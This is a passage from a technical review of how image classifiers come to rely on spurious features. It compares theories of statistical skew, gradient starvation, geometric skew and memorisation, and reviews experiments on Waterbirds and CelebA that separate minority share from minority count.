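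LaBonte and Muthukumar call the boundaries between these stages phase transitions, but they occur as training proceeds, not as λ changes. The theorem's condition on λ is that the minority share be far below 1/log d, so that the spurious score keeps growing for the whole run. For 100 digits 1/log d is 0.22, and for a million digits it is 0.07. These numbers are not predicted cutoffs, since "far below" only has a precise meaning as d goes to infinity. The theorem also covers only a run of about log(d) divided by the learning rate, so it proves only that the core feature fails to appear within that run.

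For a fixed minority share they analyse a simplified model of one neuron. The spurious score settles at log(λ/(1 − λ)), as in Qiu and colleagues' derivation, and the core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log(λ/(1 − λ)).

If the core weight starts at w₀, it catches up with the spurious weight after time log(√γ*/w₀)/R, where γ* is the settled spurious score. The following times are for w₀ = 0.01.

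| λ | Growth rate R | Time to catch up | Compared with λ = 0.9 | Same comparison using 4λ(1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 59 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 404 | 32 | 90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0018 | 3,103 | 245 | 900 |

The catch-up time rises smoothly with λ and has no threshold below λ = 1. It rises more slowly than 4λ(1 − λ) would suggest, because in this model a strong spurious feature also enlarges the neuron's output weight, which speeds up everything the neuron learns. This speedup requires one neuron to carry both features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the features ended up in different neurons, so the last column may be closer to how a full network behaves.

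The lemma excludes λ = 1, but we can set the minority share to zero in the same equations. While the core weight is small, it then grows in proportion to e^(γ/2). Since γ rises roughly with the logarithm of time, the core weight grows roughly with the square root of time, and making it ten times larger takes dozens of times as much training. This agrees with the simpler calculation, in which a core feature also grows very slowly under perfect correlation, and it suggests that a feature that starts tiny could look absent throughout any practical training run.

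### Statistical skew

The remaining theories hold the features fixed and describe how a classifier uses them, that is, how much weight it gives each one. They matter here because they can reproduce strong reliance on a spurious feature without any loss of the core feature.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is easy and always right. They study a linear classifier w_c·x_c + w_s x_s under deliberately favourable assumptions:

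- The core features x_c always determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing.
- The spurious feature x_s takes only the values +B and −B in training, and it is unrelated to the core features once we know the label.
- The classifier receives the two kinds of feature separately.
- The core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. This removes geometric skew, a separate effect that arises when small groups are easier to fit.

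Under these assumptions, the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin ignores the spurious feature at every λ below 1. Gradient descent approaches that classifier extremely slowly. For the exponential loss, starting from zero weights and with very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after a long enough time t

Ω( log[(c + λ)/(c + √(λ(1 − λ)))] / (M log(t + 1)) ) ≤ w_s B / |w_c·x_c| ≤ O( log[λ/(1 − λ)] / log(t + 1) ).

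The middle term is the spurious part of the score divided by the core part. M is the largest margin that the widest-margin classifier gives any training example, c = 2(2M − 1)/B², and Ω and O hide constant factors. Both bounds are zero at λ = 0.5, rise with λ, and shrink only with the logarithm of training time. This effect is called statistical skew. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the average gradient pushes the spurious weight up in proportion to 2λ − 1. By the time the classifier could correct this, its errors and gradients are tiny.

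When there is one core feature, equal to the label, and B = 1, they solve the dynamics exactly:

w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2λt) and w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2(1 − λ)t).

We can use these to calculate the ratio w_s/w_c at different times.

| λ | Ratio at t = 1,000 | Ratio at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training a thousand times longer cuts the ratio roughly in half at λ = 0.9 and 0.99. At λ = 1 the weights stay equal however long training runs. In the limit of infinite training, the ratio is 0 for every λ below 1 and 1 at λ = 1. This jump is the identification break in a form we can calculate. At any finite time, the ratio changes smoothly with λ.

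The core weight at λ = 1 is ½ log(1 + 2t), so it also keeps growing. Under perfect correlation, a fixed core feature as large as the spurious one receives half of the total weight. In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, networks ignored the truck completely. This difference suggests that their main difficulty was building the truck feature in the first place.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect of statistical skew on nonlinear networks by duplicating images. They started with a balanced set in which every image appeared once with the matching spurious feature and once with the opposite one. They then duplicated the majority half until it outnumbered the minority half ten to one (λ ≈ 0.91), which added no new images and left the minority count unchanged. Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time, both on handwritten digits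 and on CIFAR-10 photographs. This is good evidence that the minority share by itself affects how networks use the features. They did not retrain the last layer, so the experiment does not show whether the representation of the core feature also changed.

### Gradient starvation

Researchers often use "gradient starvation" for any case in which one learned feature leaves too little gradient for another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studied data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. Learning the frequent feature reduces the loss on examples that contain both, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

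*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. It makes three assumptions: the network is wide enough to behave as a linear function of its parameters, there are two classes, and two features interact. Let Φ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and multiply each row by that example's label. The singular value decomposition USVᵀ of this matrix splits it into separate directions, which the paper calls features. The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j, and column j of U records how much of it each example contains. If θ holds the parameters, the network's response to the features is

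z = SVᵀθ.

Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the response to j at the end of training, which means dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0. The main theorem concerns training with the logistic loss and a small penalty on the squared parameters. It takes

U = ( √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) ),

where the semicolon separates the rows and δ is a small number that measures how far the features share examples. If δ is not zero and s₁² > s₂², then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0. The stronger feature starves the weaker one, and it does so in the final solution and not only along the way.

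The effect can be abrupt. In the paper's small example, a network with 500 hidden units separates two classes of points in the plane. When a straight line cannot quite separate the points, the network uses both coordinates. When a slight shift makes them separable by a narrow margin, it uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and common kinds of regularisation do not restore its use of the vertical one.

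The theorem does not involve λ, and its features need not be the bird and the background. For the exact example from the statistical skew analysis, with n training examples, the decomposition gives "core plus spurious", with s² = 2nλ, and "core minus spurious", with s² = 2n(1 − λ). Only majority examples contain the sum and only minority examples contain the difference, so the two are not coupled and there is no starvation in the formal sense. The difference is slow to learn because few examples contain it. Coupling appears when the core and spurious features differ in size. Raising λ can therefore slow core learning with or without starvation, so observing the slowdown alone does not show whether starvation is the cause.

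The linear approximation keeps the derivatives in Φ fixed, so the theorem describes how strongly a network responds to features available at the start. It does not prove that a hidden layer fails to build new features, although the intuition behind the theorem is close to that behind the 4λ(1 − λ) derivation.

### Shortcut strength as a function of λ

Several analyses of wide or linear networks give explicit formulas for how the correlation affects a spurious feature's influence. All of them treat features as fixed.

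Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse the first steps of a two-layer network, when it still behaves almost like a linear model. If v_s and v_c are the vectors that represent the two features in the input, and the classes are balanced, their result implies that

spurious contribution / core contribution ≈ (2λ − 1) ‖v_s‖² / ‖v_c‖².

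The core contribution doesn't depend on λ, while the spurious contribution rises linearly with it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same form from a different data model. In that model, the network initially learns the spurious feature faster if β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. The crossover is at λ = 0.75 when the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, 0.625 when it is four times as strong, and 0.55 when it is ten times as strong. Like the initial-gradient crossovers for parity, this threshold in λ only determines which feature the network learns faster early in training.

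Yang and colleagues show that slightly later in training, when the minority groups are a vanishing fraction of the data, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples. R_s and R_c are the noise in the spurious and core features, each divided by the feature's size. If R_s is a tenth of R_c, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 of a target output of 1, even though it predicts the label better than the spurious feature does.

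Lim and colleagues calculate the weights after training is complete, for a linear network trained on squared error. Their data form clusters, and in the simplest case the cluster centres are at right angles to each other. The weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a fraction π of the data, with its centre at distance μ from the origin, has the size

πμ / (V + πμ²),

where V is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose there are four clusters, as in the bird example, with μ = 1 and V = 0.01. Each minority cluster then holds (1 − λ)/2 of the data, and its weight is 0.83 at λ = 0.9, 0.33 at 0.99 and 0.05 at 0.999. The majority weights stay near 0.98. The curve is flat while the clusters are large and then falls in proportion to the minority share, with the bend near (1 − λ)/2 = V. Tighter clusters move the bend closer to λ = 1, and with no variance at all the weights don't depend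 on λ until it reaches 1.

As a remedy, *Gradient Starvation* suggests penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which removes the coupling between features in its model. Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, a very strong penalty of this kind leads to the same balance of weights as squared error, a balance that still favours the majority clusters, so growing margins are not the only source of reliance on a spurious feature.

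The factor 4λ(1 − λ) also appears in regression. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates the strength of a correlation to the smallest eigenvalue of a Schur complement, a matrix describing the variation in the spurious feature that cannot be predicted from the core feature. For one balanced two-valued feature of each kind, this matrix is the single number 1 − (2λ − 1)² = 4λ(1 − λ). The factor here measures the independent variation left for telling two existing features apart, rather than the gradient left for building a new one, as in Qiu and colleagues' derivation.

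## Minority share, minority count and memorisation

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) depends on the minority share, not the number of minority examples. The same is true of Yang and colleagues' result for the first steps of training, where group sizes enter only as fractions of the whole training set. Ten minority examples among 1,000 therefore affect the average gradient as much as 1,000 among 100,000. But a large network can memorise ten images individually, and after that they do almost nothing more to help it learn the core feature.

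### What each comparison isolates

Four training sets are enough to show the problem.

| Minority count | Majority count | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 50 | 99,950 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

Going from 50 minority images in 1,000 to 50 in 100,000 cuts the minority share a hundredfold without changing the count. The count rises a hundredfold at a constant share when 10 in 1,000 becomes 1,000 in 100,000. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of share or count, because the larger set also has about a hundred times as many majority images. Those images still show birds, so they may help a network learn about birds while also making the background a more useful cue.

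The comparison also depends on whether training length is measured in passes or updates. After 100 passes over the data, a network has processed each of the 50 minority images 100 times in either set, but the network trained on the larger set has made 100 times as many updates. If we instead stop that network after as many updates as the other one made, it has processed each minority image only once.

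Many benchmarks lower the minority share from 5% to 2%, 1% and 0.5% while keeping the training set the same size. In a set of 50,000 images, this also reduces the minority count from 2,500 to 250, so the results cannot separate the effect of share from the effect of count.

Copying images partly avoids this problem. Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated majority images, which made networks rely more on the spurious feature. The digit version of the experiment had 30,000 minority examples throughout, so the minority share affects how much networks use the spurious feature even when minority examples are plentiful. But that is far more than the handful of examples a network could easily memorise.

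### Large models and small groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found signs of memorisation in networks trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The label was hair colour (blond or not blond), and the spurious feature was sex. The smallest of the four groups was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The training loss gave each group equal weight.

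The narrowest network had a worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy) of 12.4% on training images and 25.6% on test images. Wide networks classified every training image correctly, but their worst-group error on test images was above 60%. The patterns they used to fit the blond men in the training set did not hold for other blond men. With ordinary training, which does not reweight the groups, the error was above 50% at every width.

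To find out which properties of the data cause this, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial version:

1. Draw 3,000 examples, with a fraction λ in the majority groups.
2. Give each example 100 core numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on the label (+1 or −1) with variance σ_c².
3. Give it 100 spurious numbers, centred on the spurious feature's value (+1 or −1) with variance σ_s².
4. Pass all 200 numbers through m fixed random ReLU units, and fit a logistic regression to the outputs with equal weight on each group.

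Model size is the number of units, m. The spurious-to-core information ratio, σ_c²/σ_s², measures how much more clearly the spurious feature appears in the input than the core feature does. The standard setting was λ = 0.9 and a ratio of 100.

In that setting, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. As models grew, worst-group error rose and levelled off at about 55%, even though average error fell. Larger models did better on the worst group when λ was 0.5, or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when λ and the information ratio were both high enough, with the ratio at least 1. Raising λ also hurt small models, but raising the ratio hardly affected them.

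Their explanation is that a large model tends to learn whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. We can roughly check this in the standard setting. The average of an example's 100 core numbers has variance 1 around the label, so its sign is wrong 16% of the time. A model that follows the core feature therefore has to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples, while one that follows the spurious feature has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. At λ = 0.5, the second model would have to memorise 1,500, and the two strategies require equal memorisation at about λ = 0.84. This count ignores how confidently the model must classify each example, so the 0.84 figure is only approximate.

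All the simulations had 3,000 examples, so minority share and minority count changed together. Because the random units were also never trained, the results show which features a model uses but cannot show a representation degrading.

### The cost of memorising

Sagawa and colleagues make the argument precise with a linear model whose input has one core number, one spurious number and N noise numbers. Each example's noise numbers form a vector whose squared length is about σ². When N is very large, any two of these vectors are almost perpendicular. Adding α times one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes that example's score by ασ² and leaves every other score nearly the same. It also adds α²σ² to the squared length of the weight vector, so raising one score by r adds r²/σ².

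This cost matters because logistic regression without a weight penalty, trained for long enough on separable data, approaches the classifier with the smallest weights among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Sagawa and colleagues compare two ways to meet that condition. If n is the total number of examples and n_min the minority count, and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are constants, then

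- a classifier that ignores the core feature can have a squared norm as low as γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ²
- a classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least γ₃ n/σ².

A classifier that ignores the core feature memorises only the minority examples, while one that ignores the spurious feature has to memorise a constant fraction of the whole training set, because the core feature is noisy. In a large training set, which classifier memorises less therefore depends on the minority share, n_min/n. Adding majority examples increases the number of examples that the classifier using the core feature has to memorise, even if the number of minority examples stays the same.

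Their main theorem covers a minority share of at most 1 in 2,001 with at least 100 minority examples, and so at least 200,100 examples in total. If the spurious number is nearly noiseless and there are enough noise numbers for the model to memorise examples, worst-group error is at least two thirds. With no noise numbers, it can stay below a quarter if the groups have equal weight in the loss.

The result depends heavily on the noise in the core feature. Suppose instead that both features are exactly +1 or −1 and that the core feature is always right. With weights w_c and w_s, the two features together give majority examples a score u = w_c + w_s and minority examples a score v = w_c − w_s. Memorisation supplies whatever is missing from 1. For M majority and m minority examples, the squared norm is

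½u² + ½v² + M(1 − u)²/σ² + m(1 − v)²/σ²,

which is smallest at u = 2M/(σ² + 2M) and v = 2m/(σ² + 2m). The minority score v contains m but not M. So if the core feature is perfectly reliable and available from the start, the minority count alone determines how much of each minority example the model memorises.

### Geometric skew

Photographs probably lie between these two cases. The bird always determines the label, but some birds are hard to recognise. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how large a classifier's weights must be to fit handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs from core features alone, and found the size grows with the number of images. They suspect that larger sets contain more rare and difficult images.

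This makes a small minority cheap to fit. Let w_min be the smallest core-only weights that fit the minority, and w_all the smallest that fit everything. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority and add weights of about the size of w_min for the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two sizes geometric skew. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a spurious feature of ±1, they prove that the widest-margin classifier gives the spurious feature a weight w_s with

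1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

As the minority group shrinks toward zero, r approaches zero and w_s is at least about 1, which is enough to cancel the margin of a typical minority example. When the groups are nearly equal in size, r is close to 1 and w_s is close to zero.

Whether r depends on the minority share or the minority count depends on how the required weights grow with the number of images. If they grow with its square root, r is the square root of the minority share and the count has no separate effect. If they level off in large sets, r rises with the count even when the share is fixed.

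*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) traces a related effect to outliers. A widest-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples, and these usually lie further out in a larger sample from a bell curve. In the simplest case, a large class of p examples and a small class of m lie along a line. The boundary moves towards the small class by about ½(U(p) − U(m)), where U(n) is the value that one draw in n exceeds on average. Discarding data until the classes are the same size removes the shift. If the examples come from a uniform distribution, which has no tails, discarding makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for majority and minority groups.

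We can compare the three arguments' predictions for the four training sets. The memorised part is 1 − v with σ² = 100, the spurious weight is the lower bound for weights that grow with the square root of the number of images, and the boundary shift is in standard deviations.

| Training set | Share | Memorised part of a minority score | Minimum spurious weight | Boundary shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
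| 50 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 50 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The memorised part depends on the minority count, the spurious weight depends on the minority share, and the boundary shift depends on both. There is therefore no general theoretical answer to whether count or share matters, because that depends on whether the core feature becomes harder to use as the majority grows.

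Nagarajan and colleagues also showed that a classifier trained on very few minority examples can do badly on that group. They trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from personal data and chose the training examples so that using public transport agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the two agreed and 57.2% where they disagreed. A classifier trained on the original data, where transport was almost unrelated to obesity, got every test example right.

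In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green regardless of the label. With about 20 green images among 18,000, accuracy on green test images fell by at least 20 points. The drop was smaller when green images made up 10% of the set. This shows that rarity alone can lower accuracy, although the green images are not minority examples in the usual sense because their tint does not contradict the label.

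### Discarding the majority

If extra majority data make a model less likely to use the core feature, deleting them should help. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the images with equal group weights.

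Reweighting the groups and discarding majority images both give the groups equal influence on the average loss, but only discarding reduces the number of different majority images the model has to fit. In the linear model, reweighting has no effect on the final classifier once the model can fit every training example, because the classifier with the smallest weights that fits them all is the same however much each example counts in the loss. Reweighting did help large models when a strong penalty on their weights kept them from fitting every training image.

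Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared several kinds of balancing on networks pretrained on other data. Their Waterbirds results happen to provide a nearly controlled comparison of minority share and minority count. One method equalised the two classes by discarding landbirds at random, which should keep about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water. Another cut all four groups to 56 images, the number of waterbirds on land.

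| Training data | Minority images | All images | Minority share | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 240 | 4,795 | 5% | 85.5% |
| Equal classes | about 112 | 2,226 | 5% | 82.4% |
| Equal groups | 112 | 224 | 50% | 89.1% |
| Everything, with groups sampled equally | 240 | 4,795 | 50% of each batch | 87.6% |

With about 112 minority images in both training sets, raising the minority share from 5% to 50% improved worst-group accuracy by 6.7 points. Halving the number of minority images at a 5% share lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.1 points. The share therefore seems to matter more than the count here. The network with the best worst-group accuracy had by far the smallest training set.

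These results should be read with caution, partly because the classes are unequal in the full set and equal in the two reduced ones. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.0 and 1.7 points, and Idrissi and colleagues treat the results for the full set and for equal classes as similar. They chose the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which explains why ordinary training did so well. Above all, pretraining had given these networks useful features for birds, so they needed fewer minority images than a network that starts from random weights.

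Equalising the groups also raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 85.6% on CelebA, and from 61.3% to 71.8% on a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. On sentence pairs in which negation words were the spurious feature, it made little difference (67.6% against 68.9%).

A more recent method discards data without knowing which group each image belongs to. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives each image separate scores for how hard its core and spurious features are to learn, then uses both scores to select images. Ordinary training on a selected tenth of Waterbirds, about 480 images, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The selection cannot contain more minority images than the full set, so the gain must come from their share of the data or from which images were kept.

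### Rare groups without a misleading cue

The count matters more when a group is rare but no spurious feature points to the wrong label. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied the size of a group, n_g, and the size of the whole training set, n, separately. They fitted the group's loss with

σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ.

In one task, a ResNet-18 classified images of animals and vehicles, the two groups, by whether the subject moves through the air or over land. The fitted τ was almost zero for both groups, so only the group's own count mattered. For animals, σ was 1.9 and p was 0.47, which gives an error of about 20% with 500 animal images and 7% with 5,000. The total number of examples had a large influence in another task, predicting the ratings of book reviews.

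Each group in the picture task had equal numbers of both labels, so being an animal did not predict the answer. The formula also cannot describe cases where adding majority data does harm, because both of its terms shrink as data are added. The formula is therefore good evidence that count matters for a rare group, but this evidence does not extend to minority examples that contradict a strong cue.

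*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that, even for ordinary subgroups, the allocation of training data is crucial for some and irrelevant for others. The paper uses how well the subgroups separate in a network's internal representation to predict where allocation matters.

### Memorised examples in trained networks

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks directly for memorised minority examples by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and comparing its accuracy on training and test images.

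| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.8% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.0% | 12.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 1.4 |

The gap is large only for the minority groups, as expected if the network memorised their images. You et al. then zeroed the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups but by no more than 2.2 in the majority groups, while test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable. The network therefore appears to have stored some information about individual minority images in a few channels. These channels were spread over several early layers instead of only near the output.

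Memorisation does not explain most of this network's errors, though, because the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even in the training set. It had neither memorised those images nor learned to classify them by the bird. Memorisation replaced the core feature much more clearly in Sagawa and colleagues' wide networks, which fitted every training image.

You et al. also tried to prevent memorisation. They trained the network to produce similar outputs with and without its most influential channels, which raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. These gains are consistent with memorisation causing the poor accuracy, but they could come partly from rebalancing, because the method also gives more influence to examples that are difficult for the network, many of which are minority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) similarly takes a technique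 for locating memorised, mislabelled examples inside a network and adapts it to data with spurious correlations.

### Share and count in the representation

All these experiments measure which features models use to make predictions. The studies that decoded the core feature from representations of coloured digits and Dominoes images kept the total number of images fixed across correlation strengths, so the minority group's share and count fell together as the correlation grew stronger. The effects of share and count on representations have therefore not been separated.

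The nearest evidence is Izmailov and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, where a method that protects the worst group greatly improved use of the core feature but left its decoded accuracy at about 90%. This suggests that the balance of the training loss matters little for the representation, at least in a pretrained network. Memorisation could have a larger effect in a network trained from scratch. If there are few minority examples, the network may memorise them all before it has learned the core feature, and they would then provide little gradient for learning it. The minority count would then limit what the network represents, even if the minority share were high.

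A direct test would train networks from random weights on every combination of, say, 50 or 500 minority images with 5,000 or 50,000 majority images. Last-layer retraining on new, balanced images would then give a decoded accuracy for each combination. It has to use new images, because a network can separate memorised training images without representing the core feature. With m minority and M majority images, the results could be summarised by fitting

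decoded accuracy = constant + a log m + b log M.

The coefficient b is zero if only the count matters and about −a if only the share matters, since the share is close to m/M when it is small. A positive b would mean that extra majority images help the network learn the core feature.

Repeating minority images would isolate the effect of memorisation. One network could train on 50,000 majority images and 500 different minority images, and another on the same majority images and 50 minority images repeated ten times each. The minority share and the number of minority presentations would be the same, so lower decoded accuracy with the repeated images would show that the network needs more distinct examples, not just more weight on the ones it has. Each combination would also need its own reference network, trained on the same number of images at λ = 0.5, and runs at several training lengths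 to rule out a difference caused only by when training stopped.

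## Pretrained image networks when minority groups are removed

Most experiments on photographs start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Such a network may recognise birds before any training on Waterbirds. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned one on bird pictures with no minority images, and the bird feature remained almost intact. Most of that feature came from ImageNet, so the experiment is better evidence of how well networks keep a feature during fine-tuning than of how well they learn one.

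### Birds with and without minority images

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of oceans, lakes or forests. They put 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. The training set has only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. One passage by Kirichenko and colleagues lists the largest group, the 3,498 landbirds on land, as waterbirds on water. The 2019 paper confirms that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

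Kirichenko and colleagues built three versions of this set. They made the first in the usual way, with λ = 0.95. For λ = 1, they deleted the minority images, about 240 of them. For λ = 0.5, they changed the backgrounds of about 2,160 images but kept the birds. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each version for 50 epochs, and another on birds against plain grey backgrounds. They tested every network on ordinary images and on images with grey backgrounds.

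| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| λ = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| λ = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Both columns measure use. Deleting the last 240 minority images cost 35 points on ordinary images and nothing on grey ones.

These figures have no error bars, and how much the networks use the bird varies a lot between training settings. A run at λ = 0.95 with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but 100 passes instead of 50, scored only 24.1% on the worst group. The drop still seems to be real, because in a separate set of five runs with weaker weight decay, the average fell from 74.9% to 31.9% when the minority groups were missing.

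The network in the last row of the table never trained on birds in front of a forest or a lake, so it could not have learned the correlation from these images. Adding backgrounds at test time still lowered its accuracy by 20 points. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore come from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from a learned shortcut.

### One training set, two tasks

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the background determined the label and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 93.2%, 77.4% and 36.1% at λ = 0.5, 0.95 and 1. On backgrounds with no bird, it stayed between 92.7% and 93.6%. These results nearly match those for predicting the bird, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that networks prefer backgrounds.

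At λ = 1, the two tasks have the same images and labels, so both results come from the same kind of network, scored once on the bird and once on the background. On a mismatched image, an answer that is right about the bird is wrong about the background. If the two runs behaved alike, the network's answer matched the bird for 38.4% of images in one mismatched group and 100 − 36.1 = 63.9% in the other.

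We can check this against the average accuracy on the reversed task, 77.5%. Landbirds make up about 78% of the test images. If the network got nearly all matched images right, and landbirds on water were the 38.4% group, the average should be 77% or 78%. Swapping the two groups would give about 70%.

So this network's predictions matched the bird in roughly half of the images where bird and background conflicted, averaged over the two groups. The Dominoes networks, which started from random weights, scored 0% at λ = 1. A feature learned in pretraining seems to influence predictions even when the new training data do not favor it.

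### What a grey background measures

Suppose the bird adds f to the score of the correct label and the background adds g, which is negative when the two conflict. The network classifies a mismatched image correctly only if f is larger than the size of g. If f is 2 and g is −3, the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. With a grey background, which contributes about zero, the total is about 2 and the answer is right. Accuracy on grey images can therefore stay at 94% however much weight the background gains, as long as the bird's contribution keeps the correct sign.

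Kirichenko and colleagues found that in Waterbirds networks, the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

The grey test changes the image but keeps the original final layer, while decoding refits that layer to identify the bird with the forest still behind it. Their worst-group accuracies are also on different scales, because grey images form only two groups, one for each kind of bird, and the worst is therefore the lower of two numbers instead of the lowest of four.

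Nearly additive outputs make it plausible that refitting the last layer could reduce the background's influence and keep the bird's, but they don't guarantee it. If every neuron in the last hidden layer responded to bird and background in the same proportion, the output would still be a sum of the two contributions, but no reweighting of the neurons could separate them.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested how well the bird could be decoded from networks trained without the minority groups. They retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the full training set, including the minority images they had left out. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. For networks first trained with the minority groups, it was 90.2% after retraining the last layer on the same kind of subset and 92.9% after retraining it on validation images. Removing every minority image from the initial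 training therefore lowered worst-group accuracy after retraining by three points at most, and some of that gap may come from the smaller retraining set.

### Features from ImageNet

By the definitions used so far, a decoded accuracy of 89.9% suggests that the feature is present but only partly used. The floor here is the decoded accuracy of the ImageNet network before any training on birds. Comparing the 89.9% with this floor indicates whether the network learned the feature from the correlated images. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the floor for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, and also trained networks from random weights.

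| Starting weights | Further training | Waterbirds, use | Waterbirds, presence | CelebA, use | CelebA, presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Without the minority groups | 31.9% | 89.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet | Full training set | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Random | Full training set | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds the floor is 88.7%, so training without minority images added about one point. That is too little to show learning, especially since the two figures come from retraining on different images. The floor and the best result are only four points apart, so we can hardly tell whether training improved a feature or left it unchanged. The flat accuracy on grey backgrounds is hard to interpret for the same reason.

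Izmailov and colleagues found the same thing in a wider range of networks. Training on Waterbirds raised the decoded accuracy of their ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 92.9%, and that of ConvNext Large, a bigger network, from 94.0% to 94.3%. ConvNext Large was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning.

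The network that started from random weights reached only 53.9%. Without a matching run at λ = 0.5, it is unclear whether the spurious correlation caused this or whether 4,795 images are too few to learn about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they retrained all the layers from scratch on roughly 500 balanced validation images, where the background was no help, worst-group accuracy was just 35.6%. That set is much smaller, so the result is only weak evidence for their explanation, but it shows that a network can fail at this task without any spurious correlation.

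In these runs, fine-tuning on Waterbirds without the minority groups (λ = 1) did not erase the core feature that the network already had, even though the background alone was enough to fit the labels. The experiment doesn't show whether a network would have learned about birds from those images, which the Dominoes experiments test.

### When fine-tuning damages a feature

Fine-tuning can degrade pretrained features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on Dominoes images while varying each feature's noise, or how imperfectly it matched the label. Fine-tuning improved the decoded accuracy when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, but it made the network's representation worse when the core feature was noisier.

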